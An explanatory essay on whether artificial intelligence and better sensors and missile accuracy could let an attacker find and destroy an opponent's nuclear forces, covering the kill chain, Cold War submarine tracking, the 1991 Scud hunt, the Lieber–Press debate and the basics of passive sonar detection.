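# AI and the survivability of nuclear deterrents

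## What must an attacker do to disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nine states can make that threat: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Deterrence works only if the weapons would survive a surprise attack, so the nuclear powers have put missiles in concrete silos, on trucks and in submarines. Artificial intelligence has revived an old worry that an attacker could find these weapons and destroy them before they are used. Software might help the attacker by detecting missile trucks in satellite images or the sound of a submarine in ocean noise.

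A *second strike* is retaliation by the forces that survive an attack. *Survivability* is the likelihood that enough weapons outlast the attack and that their crews can still launch them. *Counterforce* means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Its most ambitious form is the *disarming strike*, a first strike meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate seriously. *Damage limitation* uses counterforce and missile defence to reduce the retaliation without expecting to prevent it all. *Mutual assured destruction* exists when two opponents each have a second strike that the other cannot take away, so whoever fires first suffers devastation in return.

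*Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss 2019) explains that US doctrine gives nuclear forces the role of limiting damage if deterrence fails. Every enemy warhead destroyed on the ground helps limit damage, but an attacker who wants to escape retaliation altogether must be certain of destroying or disabling all of them.

### Why a nearly perfect attack can fail

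The political scientist Daryl Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), gives three physical reasons why disarming a nuclear power is so hard: nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, each one does enormous damage, and missiles get through most defences. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that Russia had about 1,796 warheads deployed in January 2026. An attack that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave about eighteen.

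A missile submarine (a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles, or SSBN) is either sunk or intact, so its warheads would survive or be lost together. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that one submarine could carry up to 200 warheads, so a single escape would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. Actual loads are lower, but still more than enough to support that conclusion. Kristensen and Korda estimate that a US submarine carries four or five warheads on each missile, or 80 to 100 on a boat with twenty missiles, and that the one British submarine at sea at any time carries about 40.

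Missile defence could in principle intercept the remaining missiles, and Press thinks better radars are making this more realistic. But the United States currently has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), estimates that each has a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. A single submarine's missiles would overwhelm them.

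Analysts disagree about how much surviving force is enough to deter an attack. Those Press calls optimists hold that even a small chance of losing a couple of cities will stop most rational governments. Pessimists reply that deterrence must also work against an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war, so they want retaliation to be assured and very large. Nearly all nuclear-armed states have taken the pessimists' view when planning their forces.

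The answer also depends on what the attacker expects to happen if it does not strike. Loss suggests that leaders who believed a nuclear attack on them was imminent might settle for a "good enough" strike, because waiting would mean absorbing the whole arsenal. In peacetime, a strike that left the same handful of weapons intact would exchange safety for the loss of several cities. Outsiders do not know how many surviving weapons war planners would accept. The Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable* reports that very little is public about strike plans or their assumptions, even for the United States, which is comparatively open about its targeting policy.

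### The nine arsenals

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's January 2026 estimates. "Usable" warheads are those in military stockpiles, excluding retired ones awaiting dismantling. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces; the rest are in storage and would need some preparation.

| State | Usable warheads | Deployed | Main basing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 long-range missiles in silos and on mobile launchers; 13 missile submarines; about 60 bombers |
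| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 missiles in silos; 14 missile submarines; about 65 bombers; some bombs at European airbases |
| China | 620 | 34 | Silos, including 320 for one new missile type; mobile launchers; 6 missile submarines; 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 missile submarines; 50 fighter aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 missile submarines |
| India | 190 | 12 | 88 land-based launchers; 48 aircraft; 3 missile submarines that may be operational |
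| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 126 land-based launchers; 36 aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 50 land-based missiles; about 50 aircraft; 5 diesel-electric submarines that may carry nuclear cruise missiles |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles |

All of these figures are uncertain, and more so since February 2026, when the New START treaty expired and ended the declarations that the United States and Russia had made of their deployed strategic forces. Arsenals vary more in readiness than in size. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, and nearly all of them are American or Russian. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pakistan stores its warheads separately from its missiles, and that India and China do the same with most of theirs. An attacker who struck these states without warning could target storage sites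 as well as launchers, if it knew where all of them were.

### How states protect their weapons

The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, lists three ways to protect a nuclear arsenal, which are hardening, concealment and redundancy (having many weapons of several kinds). Mobility makes concealment last, because an enemy who has found a weapon must find it again after it moves. Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands, so its retaliation does not depend on the missiles surviving in their shelters.

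Missiles in silos are protected by the strength of the silos and by their numbers. Their positions are fixed and known, so a silo has to withstand everything except a very near miss. That protection has shrunk as missiles have become more accurate. In the Belfer Center brief, the chance that one warhead from a US submarine destroys a hardened silo rises from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent in 2017. Large numbers of silos still make an attack harder. Each of the 400 American silo missiles carries a single warhead, so an attacker who assigned two warheads to each silo would use 800 to destroy 400. China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, according to the US Department of Defense, and an attacker who could not tell the full silos from the empty ones would have to aim at them all.

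Silo missiles are also well suited to launch on warning, because they are kept ready to fire in peacetime. Infrared satellites detect the flare of the enemy's launch, and ground radars then confirm the approaching warheads. Russia and the United States require two such independent detections before they treat an attack as real. A land-based missile takes just under half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale points out that a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need fifteen or more to assess the situation and order a response. Under launch on warning, a false alarm could start a war.

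Bombers are the easiest targets to destroy. They sit on known airfields, and in the United States their weapons are stored at the bases. In a crisis, an air force can protect its bombers by spreading them over many airfields or getting them into the air. Unlike missiles, they can turn back. Press values this visible dispersal as a signal to the opponent but concedes that it can also escalate a crisis.

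A mobile launcher, often called a transporter-erector-launcher (TEL), is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. It survives by moving and hiding. Once it leaves its garrison, its crew can park it under netting, under a bridge or in a tunnel, and drive it in short bursts at night or under cloud. Russia and China both have such launchers but, as Pimpale notes, keep them in garrison in peacetime, where they are as easy to locate as a silo and much easier to destroy.

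Missile submarines depend on concealment more than any other nuclear force. They are quiet, they can stay submerged for months, and seawater blocks radar almost entirely. A submarine in port has none of these advantages, and most navies keep only a fraction of their fleet at sea in peacetime. A government can count its hardened silos and calculate what would destroy them, but it may not learn that an enemy has worked out how to follow its submarines. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because the safest part of an arsenal could become the most exposed with no outward sign.

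On an ordinary day, then, an attacker knows the position of all of a major power's nuclear weapons except those on a handful of submarines at sea. Pimpale concludes that a disarming strike is most feasible when no crisis precedes it. The targets are indeed easiest to find then, but governments have little reason to risk such an attack on an ordinary day. By the time a crisis led a government to consider one, its opponent's launchers would probably have left their garrisons and more submarines would have put to sea.

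### The kill chain

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* breaks an attack on a fleeting target into six steps, which officers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Air Force devised the sequence for air campaigns in general, but an attack on a hidden nuclear weapon requires the same steps.

To *find* a mobile launcher that has left its garrison, an attacker needs a first detection, such as a vehicle of about the right size in a radar image or an intercepted radio message. Years of watching exercises help by showing which roads and hiding places the crews prefer. To *fix* the launcher, analysts must establish that the vehicle is a launcher and locate it precisely enough to hit. The US-led coalition failed at this step in the 1991 Gulf War. Aircrews reported destroying about eighty Iraqi mobile launchers, but the official air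 power survey, which Loss quotes, could not confirm any. Most of the objects they had hit were decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers on the sensors.

To *track* the launcher, the attacker must keep watching it. If it drives into a tunnel and the attacker loses it, U.S. Air Force doctrine calls for returning to the fix step and possibly to the beginning. In the *target* step, commanders choose a weapon and obtain permission to use it. To *engage*, they fire, but the launcher can move while the missile is in flight. At 40 kilometres an hour, it would travel 20 kilometres during a half-hour flight. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most unclassified studies therefore assume the attacker bombards the whole area where the launcher might be, which uses up warheads quickly. Finally, the attacker must *assess* the result and, if the launcher survived, strike again before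 the crew fires.

An attacker is most likely to first detect a submarine near its port or in a narrow passage to the open ocean, where the attacker can place listening devices in advance. To fix the target, the attacker must distinguish a missile submarine from other vessels by its sound and narrow its position to an area that a weapon can cover. Tracking may then last weeks, with an attack submarine or a series of underwater drones staying undetected but close enough to hear a very quiet vessel. The main difficulty in targeting is getting the order to fire to a hunter that is itself under water. The engagement can be quick if the hunter is near. Assessment is harder than on land because any wreck lies out of sight. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States at times managed to trail every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during the Cold War.

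### Every target at once

An attacker that can trail every submarine is still far from disarming the country that owns them. It has to complete the chain for every launcher and every submarine, hit the silos and airfields, and finish before the victim reacts. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* says the attacker would have only minutes to destroy all the submarines and must suppress launch on warning at the same time. Even if each of the six steps in the chain works 95 times in 100, the whole sequence succeeds only about 74 times in 100.

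Attacking one type of nuclear force also makes it harder to destroy the others before they fire. Sinking submarines first would warn the missile crews ashore. If the attacker had lost track of any mobile launchers or submarines, a missile salvo against the silos would give their crews an immediate reason to fire. Press recommends a mix of hardened and mobile weapons partly because hunting the mobile ones may take time and so reveal that a larger attack is under way.

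Winter-Levy stressed to 80,000 Hours that no state can test a disarming strike against the real targets. This limit applies mainly to the last half of the chain. A navy or an intelligence service can practise finding, fixing and tracking daily on an opponent's routine patrols, as the United States did for decades against Soviet submarines. An attacker might therefore know quite well how many targets it can follow but much less well how many it would destroy.

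### Where AI could enter

More than sixty specialists met in Washington in February 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. The resulting report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), sorts the uses of AI in nuclear systems into eight groups, including monitoring, planning, and research and development. It raises the concern that an attacker with AI might identify and destroy weapons that used to be hidden, but does not estimate how likely this is.

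The most direct use of AI is to recognize targets in surveillance data. Satellites, aircraft and listening posts already collect more than human analysts can examine, and machine learning is good at finding known patterns in large amounts of data. Winter-Levy noted that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training such a system. A better classifier shrinks the area that the attacker must search and bombard. Similarly, a system trained on recordings of submarines could pick out a faint sound signature that a human listener would miss.

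Data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one estimate of each target's location, would help with the fix and track steps. A weak sonar contact, a slight disturbance of the local magnetic field and a possible wake in a radar image might together justify sending a drone, even if each may mean nothing alone. AI could also steer that drone and let many drones share a pursuit without constant human control, though most underwater drones today have short endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances.

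A less obvious use of AI is planning the attack. To strike hundreds of targets, planners must match weapons to aim points, time the weapons to arrive together, and redo the schedule whenever a launcher moves. Software that revised the plan within seconds would shorten the target step, which the U.S. Air Force says can be the longest of the six steps.

Pimpale's broadest claim is that AI could do most of the engineering work behind surveillance satellites, interceptors and guidance systems, and so make feasible a disarming force that now costs too much or takes too long to build. Pimpale expects this automation in the mid-2030s, which looks late for software, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Hardware is harder to speed up, and Pimpale accepts that the pace of a development programme is eventually limited by how fast people can carry out its experiments.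 Pimpale estimates that it would take two to five years to turn a sufficient lead in AI into a usable disarming force. In that time the defender could build more weapons, hold them at higher alert, or dig more tunnels and make more decoys for its launchers.

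## Has technology opened a new era of counterforce?

The United States spent much of the Cold War looking for hidden Soviet nuclear weapons, decades before machine learning could help. Scholars who think nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy base much of their case on how well that search went. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green (2014) use declassified histories and officials' recollections to argue that it went far better than most experts believed.

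Long and Green start with a mistake from the 1950s, when most strategists at the RAND Corporation, the research institute where much early nuclear theory took shape, assumed that the United States could not locate air bases in a country as large and closed as the Soviet Union. American intelligence was already locating them. A programme called Wringer questioned more than 300,000 people who had come back from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and from 1960 Corona satellites photographed the whole country. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew, complained that RAND had at times looked like "a set of babes in the woods" to Air Force audiences. Long and Green think outside experts later made the same mistake about submarines and mobile missiles. The comparison is limited because submarines and mobile missiles, unlike air bases, can move after they are found.

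### Trailing Soviet submarines

The first Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to cross the Atlantic to threaten American cities. Most sailed from the western Soviet Union and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The US Navy listened for them with a network of underwater microphones called the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS). At a certain depth, changes in temperature and pressure keep bending sound back into the same layer of water, where it travels a long way with little loss. SOSUS could therefore pick up a submarine from hundreds of miles away.

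SOSUS gave only a rough area to search. A nuclear-powered American attack submarine, built to hunt other vessels, then intercepted the Soviet submarine and followed it, sometimes for its entire patrol. It tracked the Soviet boat with passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal. When it lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the Soviet submarine again and guide the American one back to it. American submarines followed so closely that in 1970 alone they collided with the boats they were trailing at least three times.

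In the 1970s the Soviet navy introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. It kept them in *bastions*, sea areas where its own ships and aircraft could protect them. The water there was too shallow for sound to travel as it did in the deep Atlantic, so SOSUS lost most of its value.

The US Navy responded with plans to hunt Soviet missile submarines inside the bastions during a war, a mission emphasized in its Maritime Strategy, published in 1986. Attack submarines could detect a Delta-class submarine as it left port and trail it. The Navy also built ships that towed long, sensitive sonar arrays nearer to the bastions, and developed sensors that it could lay at short notice as temporary listening fields. The United States reportedly learned about the timing and tactics of patrols by tapping Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and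 the Sea of Okhotsk.

It is hard to judge from outside how well this worked. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Navy could identify each Soviet submarine by hull number and had attack submarines trailing those at sea, but the Navy never had to show that it could sink them before they fired. Many civilian analysts were sceptical at the time. Soviet commanders, who had a spy ring inside the US Navy, seem to have taken the threat seriously. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse, 1986) records that American officials often said in public that Moscow expected such attacks. Some arms controllers also believed the Navy's claims and were troubled by them. Tom Stefanick (1986), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, examined whether a war in Europe could set off an American naval offensive that threatened the Soviet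 deterrent.

### The search for Soviet mobile missiles

In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile on a road-mobile launcher, and was also developing a missile that travelled by rail. In July of that year a US presidential directive ordered an urgent programme to attack such targets. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. This was a goal for damage limitation, since an attack that met it could still have left up to half of the missiles intact.

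Intelligence agencies tried to learn how the launchers operated. An SS-25 weighs more than 100 tons, so only certain roads can bear it, and it travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, guards and a field kitchen. Any of these vehicles may transmit by radio. Several satellites that receive the same transmission can locate its source, but only to within an area several kilometres across. Reading the message could be more useful. If a crew reports its arrival at a numbered site, and analysts know from earlier patrols which clearing has that number, they have the launcher's precise position without seeing it. Long and Green find strong hints that the NSA broke important Soviet codes in these years, but censors have blacked out the two pages of the agency's history that deal with mobile missiles.

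The Pentagon also paid for a stealthy drone that would fly high over Soviet territory and watch the launchers continuously. The drone was very expensive, and the government cancelled it when the Cold War ended. Without it, the Air Force would often have had to bombard the area around a launcher's last known position. It therefore wanted to aim its missiles faster. A 1988 analysis concluded that new procedures could cut the time for retargeting ten missiles to just under 12 minutes. With another half an hour for the missiles' flight, a launcher that kept driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 28 kilometres away.

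AI had a small part in this effort. In the 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment sought to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans, according to the RAND researcher Edward Geist in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018). This was an early attempt to use software to shorten the target step of the kill chain.

### Why did the Scud hunt fail?

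In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. The launchers eluded the US-led coalition, whose aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against them. In his US Air Force thesis, *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment*, Robert Stanley (2006) calls the effort haphazard and suggests that mobile missiles may be America's Achilles heel. Many analysts have since cited the Scud hunt as a reason to think that China's mobile missiles are safe.

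Long and Green give five reasons why the coalition's hunt for Iraqi Scuds is a poor guide to nuclear war. Preparation seems the hardest to answer. Before the war the coalition had not identified the Iraqis' surveyed launch sites and hiding places, whereas the United States studied Soviet launchers for years. The coalition also attacked with fighter-bombers carrying conventional bombs, whose crews had to find the vehicle itself. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher that has moved some distance since it was last sighted. The stakes were also lower because Scuds were inaccurate and carried conventional explosives, so commanders would not risk many aircraft to stop them.

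The two remaining reasons depend more on the opponent. A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, which makes it easier to hide and move. The greater weight of intercontinental missiles helps an attacker looking for Russian or Chinese ones, but not an attacker looking for the smaller missiles that Pakistan or North Korea would use to threaten a neighbour.

Iraqi crews also received their orders by landline or courier, which left the coalition with few radio signals to intercept. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear power would do the same, because its leaders could not reach the crews quickly and might lose contact altogether if an attack cut the lines. A government could let the crews fire on their own authority, but Long and Green consider this dangerous and note that even threatened states have been reluctant to do it. Still, a state that feared interception more than delay could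 choose slow communications, at least during a crisis.

Even if all five reasons are right, they only remove a counterexample. As evidence that a hunt would succeed, Long and Green cite capabilities the United States has built since 1991. The RQ-170, a stealthy drone, flew over Iran and Pakistan undetected, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. In Iraq, American forces combined signals from ground antennas, aircraft and satellites to locate insurgents by their phone calls within moments. Ground sensors have become small enough to disguise as rocks. But no state has used these capabilities in war against another state's nuclear launchers. Israel's hunt for Iranian launchers in 2025 is a more recent test, but those missiles were also conventionally armed.

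Long and Green claim less than readers sometimes assume. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular date. They point out that by the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union could launch missiles within minutes during a crisis, and good intelligence about a launcher is no help once its missile has been launched.

### Does accuracy defeat hardening?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) makes the most influential case that nuclear forces in general have become less survivable. It argues that accurate missiles are defeating hardening, better sensors are eroding concealment, and arsenal cuts since the Cold War have reduced redundancy. It treats AI as one of several products of the computer revolution, alongside guidance systems, data processing and communications.

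The argument about hardening is the easiest to check because it is quantitative. The percentages in the table are from Lieber and Press's shorter version for physicists, *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), except the 9 per cent, which is from their Belfer Center brief. The last column can be calculated by multiplication if the two shots at each silo succeed or fail independently.

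| US warhead | Chance that one warhead destroys a hardened silo | Silos left out of 200 after two shots at each |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile, 1985 | 54% | 42 |
| Submarine missile, 1985 | 9% | 166 |
| Land-based missile, 2018 | 75% | 12 or 13 |
| Submarine missile, 2018 | 80% | 8 |

The submarine figure for 2018 is lower than the 90 per cent in the Belfer Center's 2017 brief. At 90 per cent, two silos would survive. Much of the improvement since 1985 came from better navigation, which lets a submarine's crew know exactly where they are when they fire.

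Lieber and Press go further and say that a comparable strike in 2018 could destroy all 200 silos. Firing two warheads at each silo, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, would not achieve that. One option is to aim more warheads at each silo, but planners long thought this pointless because of *fratricide*, in which one warhead's explosion destroys the next. A second warhead has to arrive at least three to five seconds after the first to escape its heat, blast and radiation. That leaves time for about two warheads before a dust cloud forms over the target, six to eight seconds after the first explosion. Even small particles in the cloud can wreck a warhead flying through it at high speed.

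They think greater accuracy largely removes this problem. If the first warhead destroys the silo, the dust no longer matters, and if it malfunctions on the way, it usually raises no dust. The problem came from near misses, which left the silo intact under a protective cloud, and such misses have almost disappeared. Firing four warheads at each silo, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, would leave less than one silo intact in total, on average. It would also take 800 warheads, nearly half of those the United States now has deployed.

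A more efficient method is to keep some missiles in reserve and, when a missile fails, reassign its target to one of them within minutes. American crews have had the equipment to do this since the 1990s on land and the early 2000s at sea, but Lieber and Press do not know whether US war plans take full advantage of it. They also describe a new fuse that detects whether a warhead will fall short or fly too far and changes the height of the explosion to compensate. They estimate that it more than doubles the counterforce capability of the US submarine fleet, because it lets the smaller warheads destroy silos too.

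Critics have mostly accepted the engineering. In a 2018 letter to the American Physical Society newsletter that had published the shorter article, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald found the technical point credible but of limited importance. They wrote that only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in silos, and that everyone had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. Lieber and Press replied that many states also rely on hardened shelters for aircraft and mobile missiles, reinforced bunkers for warheads, and protected command posts. China has since built hundreds of silos, which weakens the objection.

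Lieber and Press themselves raise the better objection, which is that their figures come from a targeting model that leaves out launch on warning, the attackers' skill and errors in intelligence.

### Fewer deaths from a first strike

Accuracy could also make a strike much less deadly for civilians. A nuclear explosion close to the ground draws soil into the fireball, and the soil comes down as radioactive fallout. An attacker with an accurate missile can use a smaller warhead and set it off high enough to raise very little soil, yet near enough to destroy a hardened target. According to Lieber and Press, large warheads exploding at ground level in North Korea would spread lethal fallout over parts of the peninsula, while small ones exploding in the air would produce almost none. Jan Ludvik thinks this makes striking first much more attractive, especially in a crisis (*Article Review 88*,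 2017).

The comparison applies to targets whose locations the attacker knows. Bombarding a whole district to hit a moving launcher would still kill people throughout it by blast and fire, even without fallout.

An attacker might prefer to avoid nuclear weapons. Governments that considered destroying a rival's arsenal in past crises tended to favour conventional weapons, according to Ludvik. In 2018 Lieber and Press wrote that such weapons could now destroy most types of counterforce target, a claim that Carr and MacDonald called too broad and unsupported. Yet in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Lieber and Press had stressed how far conventional weapons fall short. The largest American conventional bomb for buried targets explodes with the force of three to five tons of TNT, while the smallest US nuclear weapon explodes with the force of about 300 tons. A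 conventional weapon must hit a hardened target directly, and jamming or bad weather may throw it off target. The two statements are compatible, because a weapon may be able to destroy a type of target but not reliably enough to destroy every target of that type, as a disarming strike requires.

### Do better sensors defeat concealment?

The argument for a new era of counterforce depends more on better sensing than on better accuracy, because most nuclear powers protect their most important weapons by hiding them. Lieber and Press describe several improvements since the early Cold War. Drones, undersea vehicles and hidden ground sensors have joined satellites and aircraft. Sensors now collect more kinds of signal, and some can watch one place for months. The first American spy satellite could make out objects 25 feet across, and by 2018 commercial satellites could make out those one foot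 across. Analysts used to wait weeks for film to come back from orbit and now receive images almost at once.

Lieber and Press calculated that existing American radar satellites could image the roads around North Korean missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and that American drones could watch the country's whole road network continuously. The drones matter most, because in 90 minutes a launcher can drive 60 kilometres or disappear into a tunnel. The drones would have to survive for as long as the search lasted, but Lieber and Press say just that stealthy drones can probably operate in North Korean airspace.

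The calculation measures how much road the sensors can see, not how often an analyst or a program would recognize a launcher on that road or tell it from a decoy. The result is also specific to a small country. As Ludvik points out, Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that it does not carry over directly to Russia or China.

Carr and MacDonald mainly criticise this part of the argument, which they describe as a catalogue of trends that all favour the side doing the searching. Sensors will improve, but so will the means of defeating them, including electronic warfare against sensor networks and weapons against satellites. Because the argument does not compare hiders with seekers, they see no reason to assume that the seekers will gain the edge.

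Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work, which was why they expected rich countries to keep their forces secure more easily than poor ones. But they maintained that hiding has become harder. In their account, a launcher crew that once had little to fear deep inside its own country must now time its moves to avoid radar satellites, deal with hidden ground sensors and anticipate every other way of being found. A 1976 article by John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin listed the breakthroughs that would make a disarming strike possible, and Lieber and Press said that all of them had since happened.

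This reply supports a weaker conclusion than the one Carr and MacDonald were questioning. It gives good reasons to think that hiding takes more effort and money than it used to, but it does not estimate how long a competent crew could stay hidden, which a comparison would have to show.

### The dispute over submarines

Lieber and Press have less direct evidence about submarines at sea, as several critics noticed. Alvin Saperstein, a physicist at Wayne State University, wrote to the same newsletter that their article did not establish a significant threat to submarine-launched missiles. Saperstein argued that enough of these would survive any attack to make retaliation devastating. Lieber and Press cited the Cold War record in reply, including the periods when the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. They added that the new American submarines must evade the sensors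 of the next 30 to 40 years as well as today's.

In *New Era or New Error?*, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas (2019) object to that use of history. Better listening and data processing helped the US Navy find Soviet submarines, and Lieber and Press assume that further progress will help hunters again. Snyder and Pelopidas say this assumes the answer in advance and ignores physical limits. They would start with the maximum distance at which a hunter can hear an American missile submarine. If that distance is short, the hunter has to pick up each submarine near its port and follow it closely, but if it is long, a few sensors can cover a large area. The submarines' true noise level is secret, but they cite a 1980s estimate of 90 to 110 decibels for the Ohio class, which the United States still operates.

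Snyder and Pelopidas are right that a trend in technology cannot replace an estimate of detection range. But their objection concerns American submarines, while the Cold War evidence is about louder Soviet ones. Both sides could be correct, since American submarines may be very hard to follow while an opponent with noisier boats and less experience has good reason to worry. Russia and China also protect their submarines by keeping them close to home, where Stefanick (2025) notes that they can put the hunters at risk. Ludvik thinks secrecy prevents a firm answer from public sources. Lieber and Press can show how vulnerable submarines once were and might become, but not how vulnerable they are now.

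### Whose weapons are becoming vulnerable?

Lieber and Press made a bolder claim in 2006, when they modelled an American surprise attack on Russia and found that it could destroy Russia's entire long-range arsenal. They wrote that Russia's leaders could "no longer count on a survivable nuclear deterrent", and that China's position was worse. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, observes that a decade later they wrote more cautiously of a trend. He suggests this may be because both countries had modernized their forces, and Russia was keeping more of its submarines at sea and more of its launchers in the field. If so, Russia's response is the kind of countermeasure that Carr and MacDonald wanted the comparison to include.

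The later version allows for such responses. Lieber and Press say that countries with considerable resources can keep their forces survivable, at a price, but that poorer states facing advanced opponents will struggle. If nuclear weapons make a country secure, it should have little reason to join arms races or worry about the balance of power, yet the nuclear powers have never stopped doing either. They argue that this is because a secure arsenal can become insecure, so states keep competing to stay ahead. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of their later book and three others, replies that this pressure is stronger for some nuclear states than for others, and that fear of accidental escalation still restrains those that are vulnerable to each other.

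Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter dispute the policy more than the technology. In *Counterforce Revisited* (2005) they examined American plans for conflicts ranging from a war with China over Taiwan to one with a country such as Iran or North Korea. In 2016 they argued that the United States should not try to preserve an ability to limit damage in a nuclear war with China. They expected the benefits to be small and thought the attempt would sour relations and add to the pressure to escalate in a war. Lieber and Press accept that counterforce can provoke arms races and pre-emptive attacks, but think it may be worth the danger for a country that faces aggressive nuclear-armed opponents such as North Korea. A government that is losing a conventional war and expects its leaders to be killed or imprisoned may see nuclear escalation as its best chance of survival, and its opponent would then badly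 want the means to disarm it.

Von Hippel worries that even talking about successful first strikes encourages Russia and China to assume the worst and makes them more likely to believe a false alarm. Lieber and Press had already answered a similar complaint in 2016. They said that Russian and Chinese analysts follow American military programmes closely and do not need American professors to tell them what those programmes can do.

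Small arsenals have been vulnerable before, and nobody has attacked them. Ludvik finds that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of a first strike has ended in a disarming strike. The main reason was usually the damage the weaker side could do with conventional weapons. For North Korea, that mainly means the artillery within range of Seoul, a threat that may be smaller than governments have assumed. In *Lost Seoul?*, Anderson and Press (2025) estimate that an artillery attack during a major crisis would kill about 2,600 civilians there, far fewer than most analysts claim. If they are right, North Korea depends more heavily on its nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Lieber and Press consider those weapons among the easiest to find.

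## How are submarines detected, and what does machine learning add?

The dispute over submarines is largely about how far away a sensor can detect one. Navies search mainly by sound, because low-pitched sound can cross an ocean, while seawater quickly absorbs light and radio waves. Machine learning can help a listener pick out fainter sounds, so the same sensor can detect a submarine from farther away.

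### How sound travels in the sea

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, and faster where the water is warm or under high pressure. It bends towards water where it travels more slowly. When the sun heats the surface layer, sound bends down into the colder water below, and a sonar near the surface may miss a submarine only a few kilometres away. Climate change strengthens this effect. NATO scientists modelled the change and found that it could sharply shorten sonar ranges in areas such as the North Atlantic and the western Pacific, according to Environmental Health News' *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*.

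In shallow seas, sound loses energy as it bounces between the surface and the seabed. Stefanick (2025) reports in *Undersea nuclear forces* that east of the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can alter this loss by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000 in power. Background noise in the deep central South China Sea can also differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Stefanick points out that such variations can affect the range of passive sonar more than decades of work on quieter submarines.

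### The passive sonar equation

Whether a passive sonar detects a vessel depends on how far the vessel's sound stands out from the background at the sonar's microphones, or hydrophones. Hummel, van der Mei and Bhulai (2024), in *A survey on machine learning in ship radiated noise*, give the relationship in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio = source level − transmission loss − (noise level − array gain)

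- *Source level* is the loudness of the vessel at a distance of one metre. It runs from about 140 decibels for a small fishing boat to about 195 for an oil tanker. (Underwater decibels have a different reference level from those in air, so the numbers do not compare with those for a jet engine.)
- *Transmission loss* is the energy that the sound loses on its way to the sonar. It depends on distance, water temperature, depth and the type of seabed.
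- *Noise level* is the background sound of the sea, including waves and distant shipping.
- *Array gain* is the benefit of combining many hydrophones, which lets the sonar favour sound from one direction. A single hydrophone has none.

A sonar system registers a contact when the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds a threshold. A low threshold detects fainter submarines but produces more false alarms. Better processing, including machine learning, may let a navy lower the threshold without increasing false alarms.

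A Chinese source from the early 2000s claimed a source level of 120 decibels for China's Type 094 missile submarine. If a submarine has that source level, and we take illustrative values of 65 decibels for noise, 15 for array gain and 10 for the threshold, the sonar can tolerate a transmission loss of 120 − (65 − 15) − 10 = 60 decibels. If the sound spreads equally in all directions (spherical spreading), its power falls with the square of the distance, and the loss in decibels is 20 times the logarithm of the distance in metres. A loss of 60 decibels then corresponds to 1,000 metres.

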